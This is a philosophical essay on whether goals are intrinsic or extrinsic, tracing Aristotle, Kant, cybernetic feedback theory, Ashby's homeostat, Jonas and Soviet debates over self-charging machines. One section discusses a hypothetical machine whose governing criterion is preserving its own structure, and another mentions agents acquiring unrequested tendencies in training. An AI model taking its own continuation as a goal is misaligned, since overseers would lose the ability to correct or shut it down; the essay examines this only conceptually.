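# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Goals in Organisms and Machines: Self-Maintenance and Whether a Machine Can Have Needs of Its Own

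## What do "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" mean when said of goals?

A bacterium swimming towards sugar has, on the usual view, an intrinsic goal, and a thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees has an extrinsic one. A goal is intrinsic if it belongs to the system that pursues it, either because it arises from the system's own organisation or because reaching it is good for the system. It is extrinsic if someone or something else sets it or benefits from it. Philosophers, biologists and engineers still disagree about what separates the two cases.

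The bacterium and the thermostat both work by feedback, which means that the result of what a system has just done affects what it does next. A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims in short straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off again in a random direction. When sugar gets more concentrated along a run, the cell delays its next tumble, so on the whole it drifts towards the source. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with its setting and switches the heating on or off. Both tend to come back when pushed off course, which is why the founders of cybernetics, in the 1940s, took feedback to be the mark of purpose.

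The bacterium and the thermostat differ in what happens to them when they fail. If the bacterium finds no food, its metabolism (the chemistry by which a living thing gets energy from food and builds and renews its body) runs down, and it eventually dies. If the room falls to 12 degrees, the people in it get cold but the thermostat is unharmed. So it makes sense to say that sugar is good for the bacterium, but it sounds odd to say that 20 degrees is good for the thermostat. This is only an intuition so far. A sceptic could reply that the bacterium is also a machine, a chemical one with a long evolutionary history, and that calling something "good" for it is just a manner of speaking.

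Teleology is the explanation of things by their ends. *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as the "appeal to ends or goals". The German philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728 from the Greek *telos*, meaning end. "A fork has prongs so that it can hold food" is a teleological explanation, and it is unproblematic because whoever made the fork had that end in mind. Such explanations are more awkward in biology. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh complained that his colleagues had for a while been willing to write that a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, instead of the more natural statement that it came ashore *to* lay them. In 1958 he proposed the word "teleonomy" for this kind of end-directedness, so that biologists could describe it without suggesting that the future end causes the behaviour.

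Ernst Mayr, another biologist, adopted the term "teleonomy" and in 1965 narrowed it to systems that operate on a program of coded information, which in an organism means its DNA. One of his examples was the wood thrush's fall migration. If a biologist writes that the thrush migrates "and thereby escapes" the winter, instead of "in order to escape" it, the sentence leaves out the reason the bird leaves, which is that an inherited program governs the flight. Mayr's definition is useful to biologists, but it doesn't help much with the bacterium and the thermostat. It doesn't exclude programs written by human engineers, so a digital thermostat would seem to qualify. Teleonomy distinguishes behaviour that has a goal from behaviour that has none, but it doesn't settle whose goal it is.

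### The bed and the watch

Aristotle's *Physics* contrasts things that exist by nature with things that exist by art. Animals and plants have within themselves a principle of motion and rest, which for him covered growth and alteration as well as movement from place to place. A bed or a coat, as such, has "no innate impulse to change", though the material it is made of does. A bed pushed off a cliff falls because it is made of heavy material, not because it is a bed. Antiphon had argued that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed. He concluded that the wood is the bed's real nature and the arrangement is only incidental. Aristotle replied that humans, unlike beds, produce others of their kind, so a living thing's form passes from one generation to the next and is its nature more than its matter is.

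However, having a source of change inside is not quite enough. When a doctor cures himself, the cause of the cure is in the patient, but being a patient is not what gives him his medical skill. Aristotle thought that some artefacts can likewise cause changes in themselves, though not in virtue of what they are. A thermostat with its sensor and switch in one box is arguably an example. But Aristotle denied that any artefact has in itself the source of its own production.

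This contrast is broader than one between organisms and machines, since the *Physics* also counts earth, fire, air and water as natural. Fire is included because it rises of its own accord, but few people now would say it has goals. Aristotle needed a further argument that nature works towards ends, and he offered several. Swallows build nests and plants send their roots down for food without deliberating, but he thought it absurd to deny purpose for that reason, since "Art does not deliberate" either. On a rival account, which he connected with Empedocles, front teeth come up sharp and back teeth broad by mere necessity, and the animals whose parts happened to fit together survived while the others perished. Aristotle replied that teeth come up this way always or nearly always, that coincidences are not so regular, and that teeth must therefore be for an end. His reply assumes that coincidence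 and purpose are the only options. Natural selection acting on inherited variation produces the same regularity with no purpose at the start, so this argument has lost its force, whatever one thinks of the contrast between the bed and the tree.

Immanuel Kant came closer to the modern question in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). He first separated inner purposiveness from relative purposiveness, which is usefulness to something else. For example, when the sea withdrew from northern lands, it left great tracts of sand. Pines do well on sandy soil, and pine forests later grew there. But we can say the sea laid down the sand for the sake of the pines only if we already take the existence of the pines to be a purpose. Likewise, oxen need grass and people need oxen, but then we would have to show why there should be people. This chain of uses never reaches anything unconditional, so Kant turned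 from what a thing is useful for to how its parts relate to one another.

Kant provisionally defines a *natural purpose* as a thing that is "both cause and effect of itself". His example is a tree. It produces another tree of the same kind, and so keeps its kind going. It also produces itself as an individual, because it grows by turning matter from outside into its own material. Its parts also depend on one another for their upkeep. The tree produces its leaves, but it will die if it loses them repeatedly.

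Kant then made this more exact with two conditions for a natural purpose. The first is that the parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole. A watch meets this condition, but only because the watchmaker had an idea of the whole and cut each wheel to fit it. In the same way, the thought of future rent leads a man to build a house. The second condition is that the parts must produce one another, without depending on an idea in someone's mind. A watch does not meet this condition, because one wheel moves another but does not produce it. Nor does a watch replace its lost parts, repair itself or build other watches out of foreign material. A machine has only "moving power", whereas an organised being has "formative power", and each of its parts is both an end and a means.

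By this standard the bacterium clearly belongs with the tree. Its membrane holds in the enzymes that help to build the membrane, and it uses energy from food to grow the filaments that carry it to sugar. No part of a thermostat makes any other part. One difficulty is that the definition is about how a body is organised, and it takes a further step to get from "the parts exist for the sake of the whole" to "this swimming has the survival of the whole as its goal". Modern successors of Kant's account try to supply that step. Another difficulty is that a thing can be capable of repair, replacement or reproduction without being capable of all three. A mule leaves no offspring, but its organs keep one another alive, and a watch that could replace its own worn wheels would still lack the other abilities. Kant held that artificial instruments could never have parts that produce one another, which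 is at least partly a prediction that engineers can test.

He also cautioned that the concept of a natural purpose is "regulative" and not "constitutive", meaning that it guides how we investigate organisms but does not establish what they are. Anatomists who want to know why a creature has a certain part assume that nothing in it is in vain, and without that assumption they would have nothing to guide their research. It doesn't follow that nature has purposes. Kant traced our need for the assumption to the human understanding, which has to work from parts to wholes, and he allowed that a different understanding might find the ground of an organism in mechanism alone. He was nonetheless sure that no human being would ever understand the production of even a blade of grass by mechanical causes. In a later passage of the *Critique of Judgment*, he held that we can make no objective judgement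 for or against an intelligent author of the world standing behind organisms. On his terms, then, we have to study the bacterium as if it had a goal of its own, but it would be too strong to say flatly that it has one. Later writers disagree about whether anything stronger than this "as if" is true.

### Source, beneficiary and finality

"Intrinsic" is confusing partly because people use it to answer three different questions. The question of *source* is what caused the system to pursue the goal, which may be a designer, natural selection, training or the system itself. The question of *beneficiary* is whose continued existence or good the goal serves. The question of *finality* is whether the system pursues the goal for its own sake (a final goal) or as a means to another goal (an instrumental one).

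All of these have some basis in Aristotle. He says that a bed does not contain the source of its own production. He also says that the phrase "that for the sake of which" has two senses. He repeats this in *De anima*, whose translators usually take the two senses to be the purpose aimed at and the being who benefits. In his example of someone who walks for the sake of health, health is the end, and losing weight, drugs and surgical instruments are means to it.

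| Case | Source | Beneficiary | Final or instrumental? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Natural selection; on some accounts the cell's own organisation as well | The bacterium and its descendants | Instrumental to staying alive and dividing |
| Thermostat holding 20 degrees | The manufacturer and whoever turns the dial | The people in the room | Final, as far as the device goes |
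| Guard dog barking at a stranger | Inherited temperament, breeding and training | Mostly the owner; the dog gets its keep | Could be either |
| Hired worker stacking shelves | The employer, with the worker's agreement | The employer through the work, the worker through the wage | Usually instrumental to the wage |

As the last column shows, if "intrinsic" meant "final", the thermostat's goal would be intrinsic and the bacterium's goal of reaching sugar would not. Holding the temperature at 20 degrees serves no further goal within the thermostat, whereas swimming towards sugar is a means to staying alive. The swimming is instrumental in the sense that it helps keep the cell going, not because the bacterium has a plan. So people can't mean finality when they say that only the bacterium acts for itself.

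The source of a goal does not cleanly separate the bacterium from the thermostat either. If natural selection gave the bacterium its sugar-seeking in the way that a manufacturer gives a thermostat its switch, then both goals came from outside. A defender of the contrast has to show that natural selection is a different sort of source from a designer, show that the cell's present organisation also counts as a source, or appeal instead to who or what benefits from the goal, since the bacterium and the thermostat do differ in that respect.

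The dog and the worker each have both kinds of goal. Kant listed the dog among the animals whose service to man is a merely external purpose, but the dog's body is as good an example of a natural purpose as his tree. Guarding is largely the owner's goal, while the dog's hunger is its own. The worker got the job of stacking shelves from someone else, but he took it for reasons he already had, such as rent and food, and he will probably leave if the wages stop. His extrinsic goal depends on goals of his own, whereas the thermostat has no goals of its own behind its 20-degree target.

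A goal's source can also differ from its beneficiary. A patient who walks every day on her doctor's orders has a goal that came from someone else but serves her. If a man decides to give a kidney to a stranger, the goal is his own but serves the stranger. Both goals are intrinsic under the definition at the start, which requires only that a goal arise from the system *or* serve it. Two people could agree on every fact about a robot and still disagree about whether its goals are intrinsic, if one means where the goals came from and the other means who benefits.

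### Curiosity as "intrinsic motivation"

Psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" for doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, as when a child works at a puzzle with no prize on offer. The term concerns finality, meaning whether the child does the puzzle for its own sake, and not where the child's liking for puzzles came from or whether puzzles benefit the child.

Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the phrase for a technique in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. For example, a program learning a maze might get one point for reaching the exit. If it wanders at random, it may never reach the exit, and then it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore add a bonus for behaviour that resembles curiosity,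 such as entering a room for the first time or meeting a situation that the program predicted badly. They call the bonus intrinsic because the learning system calculates it, while the point for the exit comes from the game. But a programmer chose the bonus to get the maze solved, so it is extrinsic in both source and beneficiary, like the thermostat's setting.

The same care is needed with AI agents built on language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. An agent adds software that lets the model use tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back to it, and repeats this until the task is finished. When a user asks for a flight to Lisbon, it is easy to say where the goal came from and who gains if the agent reaches it. This is harder to say of a tendency that the agent picked up in training and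 nobody asked for, because the company that trained the agent is in one sense the source of the goal but may not have wanted it.

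## Does feedback give a machine a purpose of its own?

The claim that feedback gives a machine a purpose of its own goes back to a seven-page paper by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach a plane's height, and by then the plane would have flown about two miles, according to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015). The predictor had to calculate from the plane's path where the plane would be when the shell arrived.

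Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study objects of every kind, living or not, by their input and output alone. Input is anything outside the object that changes it, and output is any change the object makes in its surroundings. They deliberately left out how the object is built inside. "Behaviour" then covers any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside, and they sorted it by a series of divisions:

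- Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive, because the energy comes from the thrower.
- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and random otherwise.
- Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal correct it along the way.
- Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if it allows for where the goal is going. An amoeba merely follows a moving source, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be.

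They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but denied that purpose is only a matter of interpretation, at least in people. Someone who lifts a glass of water to her mouth chooses that result, and the muscle contractions follow automatically, so they called the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact".

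### The clock, the gun and the torpedo

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to move without purpose. A clock moves in an orderly way and its maker had a purpose in building it, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. People do use guns to hit things, but a gun fires the same way when someone shoots at random, so hitting a target is not part of how it works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different, because it turns when the target ship turns. They called such machines "intrinsically purposeful" and said that engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for them.

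Unlike the gun, the torpedo has negative feedback. The difference between where it is heading and where the target lies produces a signal that turns the rudder to reduce that difference. If the correction is too strong, the torpedo overshoots, corrects too far the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses. A patient with a damaged cerebellum does something very similar when he carries a glass of water to his mouth. His hand shakes more and more as it gets closer, and the water spills. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control such feedback. The comparison between machine and animal therefore led to a hypothesis about the brain, as well as providing a way to describe both.

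Their criterion is not entirely consistent. They say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also include a class of purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement once it has begun. Presumably the signals that count for the snake are the ones that arrive before the strike. But a person aiming a gun also gets such signals, and the difference between the snake and the gun is that the snake does its own aiming.

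The definition did remove the old suspicion that "teleology" makes a future end the cause of present behaviour. Under it, the present error causes that behaviour, and a teleological machine can be as deterministic as any other.

Here, though, "intrinsic" means only that the target affects how the torpedo moves. A goal can be intrinsic in this sense regardless of where it came from or who benefits from it. The torpedo's goal came from the navy, which wanted the ship sunk, and the torpedo is destroyed in achieving it.

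### Taylor's objections and the missing target

The American philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper in 1950, and Rosenblueth and Wiener, who had co-written it, replied the same year. Their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), began by listing what he disliked: their criteria for purpose, definition of behaviour, treatment of vagueness, use of "correlation", and statement that a system can reach a final condition. They complained that there seemed to be "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object".

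Taylor's most important objection was that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Every process ends somewhere, so if a wall clock stops at eleven, we need some reason for denying that this position was its goal. The example comes from the Hungarian philosopher Edit Rózsahegyi's *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* ("On the philosophical content of the concept of 'inner purpose' in cybernetics", 1969), which reviews the whole dispute. She thought the cyberneticists could answer the objection, because the position at eleven explains nothing about how the clock ran beforehand, whereas nobody can explain the torpedo's turns without mentioning the target.

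According to Rózsahegyi, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that we should recognise purpose from the nature of the act, without speculating about the structure and nature of the thing performing it. The designer's intentions are therefore irrelevant. The goal of a torpedo that homes on sound is the source of the sound, the goal of a light-seeking machine is the light, and the goal of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit. A machine could also have a negative goal, such as avoiding light.

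Taylor was not satisfied, and in a rejoinder, also published in 1950, he described a car that follows a pedestrian, gets closer and perhaps hits him. The driver may have meant to run the man over, or only to frighten him, or the brakes may have failed, and we can't tell which from the car's path. Taylor concluded that purpose requires a desire for some future state and a belief about it, both of which come before the behaviour. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold, even if he never thought about it.

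The car example is less damaging than it looks. A cyberneticist would want to see whether the car follows the pedestrian when he jumps aside. If it does so every time, failed brakes are no longer a plausible explanation. It would be harder to tell a driver who means to kill from one who means to frighten but swerves away too late, so Taylor is probably right about human intentions. But his definition separates creatures with minds from everything else, so it doesn't help much with the contrast between organisms and machines. A bacterium has no beliefs or desires in any ordinary sense, so it would lack purposes just as the torpedo does.

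Israel Scheffler, another American philosopher, raised a different problem in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). The 1943 definition treats the goal as both a final state and the source of the signals that guide the behaviour, but these can't be the same thing. The final state of the torpedo's run is the collision, which can't send signals because it hasn't happened yet. The signals come from the ship, which exists throughout the run. On this account, the "goal" has to be an existing object, and the 1950 examples of the light and the rabbit seem to confirm that reading.

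But purposeful behaviour often has no such object. Taylor's example was a man looking for the philosopher's stone, which does not exist and so cannot guide him. Scheffler's was a person who aims to become humbler from day to day. Scheffler concluded that feedback can explain some purposeful behaviour in both machines and living things, but not the rest.

### The goal as a setting

Rózsahegyi thought that Scheffler had found a real confusion but had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. On her analysis, the machine needs something inside it that represents the final state in advance. Her main example is a ship with a motor-driven rudder. When the ship drifts off course, a helmsman or an instrument detects the drift, and the wheel turns. One electrical device converts the turn of the wheel into a voltage, and another produces a voltage that corresponds to the rudder's actual position. A comparing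 unit subtracts one voltage from the other, and the amplified difference drives the motor, which turns the rudder until the difference is zero.

Engineers call the first voltage a reference signal. It exists now, so the machine's present behavior doesn't have to be caused by a future state, and it can guide the machine whether or not there is a target in the world. The 20-degree mark on a thermostat similarly controls the heating without an external target. Rózsahegyi was willing to call the reference signal an internal goal because it represents the final state in advance and steers the machine without outside intervention. A rifle has no such goal, because its final state, a bullet in the deer, exists in advance only in the hunter's head and in the way the gunmaker shaped the weapon to suit such plans. The rifle fires just the same if someone who has never seen one pulls the trigger by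 accident.

On her view, the internal goal is seriously limited because inside the machine it is only a quantity. The voltage has a size and a sign, but nothing in the circuit makes it a voltage *for keeping a straight course*. The same apparatus, working on the same principles, could hold the ship off the straight line if someone wanted that. To explain why the machine has this setting and what the setting means, we have to refer to what its builders were trying to do. Rózsahegyi concludes that inner purposiveness is a legitimate description of how a machine is organised, but that we arrive at it by leaving out the human activity that gives the goal its content. She accuses Wiener and his colleagues of going beyond this limited description without noticing, when they named lights, ships and rabbits as the goals of their machines.

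One can test her view on the torpedo that homes on sound. Suppose a ship tows a noise-maker some way behind it, as Allied ships did later in the war, and the torpedo steers toward the noise-maker. Its circuits have reduced the error to zero, just as they would have done with a ship, so it has failed only by the standard of the people who fired it. The feedback alone therefore doesn't determine whether the torpedo's goal was the ship or merely the loudest noise, which is roughly what Taylor suspected.

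Animals make similar mistakes. A frog will snap at a small dark pellet that moves like a fly. Here too, the frog's movement alone doesn't tell us whether its goal was a fly or any small dark moving thing. But we can call the snap a mistake without mentioning anyone else's plans, because the pellet won't feed the frog. This suggests that we should look at what happens to a system when its regulation goes wrong, which feedback theory can also describe.

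### Ashby's homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, tried to explain how an animal can learn what to do when it has not inherited the right behaviour. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he started from "essential variables", quantities such as body temperature or blood sugar that must stay within limits for the animal to survive. He defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits. He refused to assume that any action happens because it is useful, since usefulness was what he wanted to explain.

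His example is a cat that has never come across a fire. It may walk up to the flames, go round them or sniff at them. If an ember rolls onto the cat, the burn pushes some essential variable towards its limit, and the cat changes what it is doing. It can't foresee which change will help, so it tries one thing after another until it finds a distance from the fire at which its essential variables stay within bounds.

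The homeostat, which Ashby built in the late 1940s, does this with electric currents. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes it as four interconnected units that settle into a pattern of currents able to resist disturbances from outside. It works as follows:

1. Each unit carries a pivoted magnet. The magnet's position determines the current that the unit sends to the other three and back to itself, and the incoming currents in turn move the magnet.
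2. The magnet has a central range, which plays the part of the safe limits of an essential variable.
3. The experimenter disturbs the machine, for instance by pushing a magnet or reversing a connection. If the existing wiring is stable, all four magnets drift back to the centre.
4. If the wiring is unstable, a magnet moves out of its range and stays out. A relay then moves a switch in that unit to its next position, which changes how strongly, and in which direction, the unit responds to the currents. The switch has 25 positions, and Ashby took the values for them from a table of random numbers.
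5. If the new wiring is stable, the magnets return and the switching stops. Otherwise the switch moves on again. With four units there are 25 × 25 × 25 × 25, or 390,625, combinations to try.

The homeostat has two feedback loops. One runs through the currents and corrects small disturbances, as in a thermostat. The other runs from the limits to the wiring and changes how the machine corrects itself. Ashby called a system with both loops "ultrastable". A thermostat with its wires crossed will keep heating a hot room. With the same fault, a homeostat will usually find a different arrangement that works without being told which one to use.

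The homeostat is an advance on the torpedo because it finds its own means of reaching its goal. But Ashby set the limits. He decided how far a magnet could swing before the switch moved, and he could have chosen a narrower or wider range, or made the switch move when the magnet was in the centre. The machine would then have searched in the same way for a setting that kept its magnets at the edges. Rózsahegyi made the same point about learning machines in general. The builder has to supply the limiting values first, so learning changes how the machine reaches its goal but doesn't change the goal's status.

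The cat didn't choose its own limits either, but nobody could have set them anywhere else, because a body temperature of 50 degrees would kill the cat whatever anyone had decided. In the homeostat, the central range only *represents* survival. If all four magnets hit their stops and stay there, the machine's physical condition is the same as before.

### Serving a purpose and having one

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas based his objection on this difference. In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), later reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life*, he argued that the cyberneticists had confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launched it. Feedback makes it more useful than a gun, because it can deal with a moving target, but needing less supervision doesn't give it aims of its own.

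Jonas thought the torpedo lacked needs, and that more elaborate sensing or steering would not supply them. The torpedo has something like perception and something like movement, and feedback connects the two. An animal also has a reason to connect them, because its body exists only as long as it keeps taking in matter and energy and turning them into itself. A machine exists whether it is running or at rest, but an organism has to keep going to exist at all. It can therefore gain or lose by what it does, and for Jonas this makes its goals its own.

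The distinction fits the bacterium and the thermostat very well, but it is less clear what kind of fact Jonas meant. Sometimes he described need as a matter of metabolism, which a chemist can study, and sometimes as a kind of concern the organism feels for its own existence.

A cyberneticist can use the ambiguity in "having a stake". If it means having feelings, it is hard to justify saying that a bacterium has one. If it means that the system will fall apart unless it keeps regulating itself, the stake is a fact about variables and limits, of the kind Ashby described. The British neurophysiologist Grey Walter, who built some of the first autonomous robots, gave a version of the test. He thought we may speak of a mechanism's purpose when it has a feedback loop and we know which variables the loop controls and what would happen if the control failed. In a lavatory cistern, failure leaves the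 tank empty or overflowing. But the float controls the water level and the water level controls the float, so one could also describe the cistern as a device for holding a float at a constant height. Walter accepted that we need evidence of what the cistern was designed for to choose between these descriptions.

No designer can tell us what the regulation of body temperature is for, but we can look at what happens when it fails. If it fails for long enough, the animal dies and the regulating mechanism is destroyed with it. The cistern and the homeostat are not destroyed when their regulation fails. But Jonas's argument doesn't show that engineers could never build a machine that would be. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already allowed for this possibility in 1943, when they wrote that engineers might one day make robots out of proteins and that "the ultimate model of a cat is of course another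 cat", whether born or synthesised in a laboratory.

I think this is the best reply the cyberneticists can make, and it works against anyone who holds that no machine could have a stake in what it does. But it requires them to give up their original claim that feedback gives a machine a purpose of its own, since the torpedo has feedback and no stake. They also have to give up studying things by input and output alone. The 1943 paper does compare the insides of organisms and machines: proteins with metal, ions with electrons, and the 115 million rods of the human eye with the single scanning beam of a television. But it leaves out the difference Kant had stressed, that an organism makes and replaces its own parts. Rózsahegyi ended her paper at about this point. She wrote that if the purposiveness of plants and animals is only a formal likeness to human purpose, it hardly differs in principle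 from a machine's, and that one has to study organisms to find out whether it is more than that.

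## What did Soviet writers argue about self-charging and isolated machines?

In 1959, ten years before Rózsahegyi's paper, Soviet writers were already arguing about whether organisms have purposes that machines lack. M. N. Andryushchenko had declared in the journal *Filosofskie nauki* ("Philosophical Sciences") that "A machine has no aim, no needs, and no criteria". Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in (1961) challenged her in *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*. The journal published their article and her reply in its fourth issue of 1960, and a US government agency translated both the following year. The three critics thought that a machine could in principle think and set goals for itself. Andryushchenko thought it couldn't, as long as it worked by the laws of inorganic matter. Her main argument was about what happens to a machine when it loses contact with its surroundings.

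The dispute depends on dialectical materialism, the official Marxist philosophy of the Soviet Union, which arranged matter in ascending "forms of motion", from the physical through the organic to the social. It held that each higher form grows out of a lower one when enough quantitative changes add up to a new quality, which the laws of the lower form could not fully explain. So neither side could say that an organism has an immaterial soul or that it is just complicated physics.

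Borshchev and his co-authors used this doctrine to argue in the machine's favour. Life arose from inorganic matter as its organisation became more complex, and nobody thought it disrespectful to life to try to create it artificially. They asked why greater complexity in automatic machines could not also produce a new quality, analogous to thinking. They considered it parochial to object that thought has only ever arisen in living things, because that objection relies on what happened to occur on Earth.

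### A machine that chooses its own program

Borshchev and colleagues conceded that the machines of their day followed more or less rigid programs and had no aims of their own. They then described a machine that might have them. People would write a general algorithm for it. The machine would apply this algorithm to information from artificial sense organs and to human knowledge stored in a formal language, and so draw up several versions of a second algorithm to control its own behaviour. It would compare these versions by a general criterion and run the best one. Borshchev and colleagues suggested that choosing a version would amount to setting a goal, and running it would amount to carrying the goal out.

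Their example of a criterion was "the storage by the machine of its own structure". "Storage" is probably a mistranslation of *sokhranenie*, which can mean either storing or preserving. Preservation makes better sense here, because storing a blueprint of itself in memory would give the machine no basis for choosing one program over another. If this guess is right, the machine chooses whichever program will best keep it intact, and its goal arguably benefits the machine itself.

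However, the machine sets only instrumental goals. Its final goal, self-preservation, comes from the people who wrote the general algorithm. This doesn't seem to have worried Borshchev and colleagues. They quoted Lenin's remark that human aims too "are engendered by the objective world", presumably to suggest that if the machine's goals weren't its own because they came from outside, people's goals wouldn't be their own either.

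They took their definition of an aim from another Soviet philosopher, V. P. Tugarinov, who said that a person has an aim when he pictures the result of an action before he acts. Their machine, which compares programs before it runs one, fits this definition better than a bacterium, which pictures nothing. But Andryushchenko had mentioned needs as well as aims and criteria, and she built her reply on their failure to say what their machine would need.

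### What the toy needs

Andryushchenko readily agreed that a machine might have a quality *analogous* to thought, but she objected when her critics went from this to saying that the machine thinks. She said that a model of a conditioned reflex is likewise not a reflex. A conditioned reflex is a learned response to a signal, as when a dog salivates at a bell that has regularly come with food. She thought its essential feature was that it helps the animal survive, because something that used to mean nothing to the animal becomes a sign of something it needs.

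Her example was a cybernetic toy that someone "teaches" to go round an obstacle. The toy feels no pain when it hits the obstacle, and going round it does not meet any need of the toy's own. "Man predetermined the character of the reaction", she wrote, and he could just as well have made the toy keep hitting the obstacle.

The wiring of one such toy illustrates her point. *Simple cybernetics* (Kopytov, Salov and Shorikova, 1965) gave instructions for building a transistor "tortoise" that steered towards light and ran for three hours on three torch batteries. When it bumped into something, a relay reversed its motors, so that it backed off and turned. It also had a "conditioned reflex" that lasted 40 to 60 seconds. If someone blew a whistle at the moment of a collision, a timer started, and until it ran out, a whistle alone made the tortoise back away. Without the reversing relay, the tortoise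 would push against the wall until its batteries ran down, but this would do it little lasting harm, and new batteries would get it running again.

The difference between the animal and the toy is that an animal that kept walking into things would come to harm and the toy would not, as with Ashby's cat and his homeostat. It isn't enough to say that the toy's designer could have chosen otherwise, since a mutation could also produce such an animal. Andryushchenko knew of Ashby's work, and she accepted that a machine like his could find solutions its designer had not foreseen, though only by criteria that someone had assigned.

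The machine that preserves its own structure is a harder case for her, because going around an obstacle might really keep it intact. She didn't directly discuss self-preservation as a criterion, but she could have said that the designer was free to choose a different criterion, just as Ashby was free to move the homeostat's limits.

### Poletaev's valves and Teplov's tortoises

Andryushchenko, like Jonas, held that needs come from metabolism. An organism has to draw in energy to keep its temperature from evening out with that of its surroundings. If its exchange of substances with the environment stops "even for a short period", she claimed, irreversible reactions set in and it disintegrates. Sensitivity and eventually thought developed as ways of securing this exchange. She considered the exchange of information, which cyberneticists cared about most, secondary to the exchange of matter.

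I. A. Poletaev suggested in his book *Signal* that a machine could have something like a metabolism if failed units and burnt-out valves were replaced with new ones. Andryushchenko, whose account of Poletaev is hostile, dismissed the comparison as frivolous. She pointed out that matter passes in and out of inanimate things too, but in an organism it changes chemically, and what leaves includes the breakdown products of the body itself.

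She was right that a technician who replaces a valve does not give the machine a metabolism, but her emphasis on chemical change seems misplaced. Some sea slugs take chloroplasts, the parts of a plant cell that capture light, from the algae they eat and keep them working inside their own cells. This is close to fitting a ready-made component, and the slug is no less alive for it. The more important difference is surely that the slug fits the component itself, and her argument does not rule out a machine that would do the same.

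L. Teplov's *Essays on Cybernetics* (1959) contained a better example for Andryushchenko's opponents. Teplov imagined small devices powered by rechargeable batteries that sunlight charges directly. When their charge is low, they move towards the sunny side, as if looking for sunlight. Once they are fully charged, they move into the shade, as if to avoid taking in any more. This description comes from Andryushchenko, who was arguing against it, so Teplov may have claimed more or less for his devices than she suggests.

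The translation calls them "eurygasters", the name of a genus of insects. Teplov probably wrote *cherepashki*, "little tortoises", though this is an inference. *Поврежденность зерна пшеницы вредной черепашкой Eurygaster integriceps Puton* (Kapustkina and Frolov, 2022), an article on damage to wheat, uses the same Russian word for a pest of that genus, so a translator could easily have taken it to mean the insect. "Tortoise" was already the usual name for small light-seeking robots, after the ones that Grey Walter built in England. There was a Soviet one by 1959, according to *1959 – Sverdlovsk Cybernetic Tortoise* on the website Cyberneticzoo.

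Andryushchenko admitted that Teplov's tortoises seem "at first glance" to act on needs of their own, since, unlike the toy, they find their own energy and stop when they have enough. In reply, she imagined cutting one off from its surroundings. She argued that the tortoise "retains its structure for any length of time" and starts working again after a fresh charge, whereas an isolated organism disintegrates. She added that visitors to an industrial exhibition could see computers standing idle, and that isolation was the best way to keep them safe.

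If she was right about that, a machine whose criterion is its own preservation might well score highest with a program that switches it off and leaves it in dry storage.

### The isolation test

Andryushchenko's argument can be called the isolation test, since it asks what becomes of a system when its exchange with its surroundings stops. For Teplov's tortoise it runs like this:

1. If a system has a need of its own for exchange with its surroundings, it disintegrates irreversibly when the exchange stops.
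2. The tortoise does not disintegrate. It stops, and it starts again when something recharges it.
3. So the tortoise has no such need, and its search for light does not express one.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that the tortoise has no needs of its own. To show that organisms do have such needs, Andryushchenko also has to assume the converse of the first premise, that anything which disintegrates in isolation has a need of its own. Some living things are possible counterexamples to the first premise, as are some lifeless things to its converse.

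Some bacteria respond to starvation by forming spores, which can lie dry for decades with no detectable metabolism and then germinate. Tardigrades, animals about a millimetre long or less, can lose almost all their water and revive when wetted years later. This was not new in 1960. The Dutch microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek had revived tiny animals from dried gutter dirt in 1702. More recently, women have given birth to healthy children from embryos stored for about thirty years in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. The spore, the dried tardigrade and the frozen embryo all keep their structure and can start again, as Andryushchenko said of Teplov's tortoise, and by her first premise they have no needs.

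A defender could accept this and say that a tardigrade has no needs while it is dry and regains them with the water. That isn't absurd, since a dried tardigrade is not hungry. But then we can't compare a resting machine with an active organism, as Andryushchenko did with the computers at the exhibition. Both have to be active when the exchange stops. The difference then returns, although only for active systems, because an active tardigrade kept wet and warm without food will eventually starve, while a running robot that loses its power supply stops with its parts unchanged.

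Organisms often make themselves dormant. A bacterium takes several hours to build a spore, and many tardigrades die if they dry out too fast to prepare. The frozen embryo is an exception, because technicians add the antifreeze and control the cooling.

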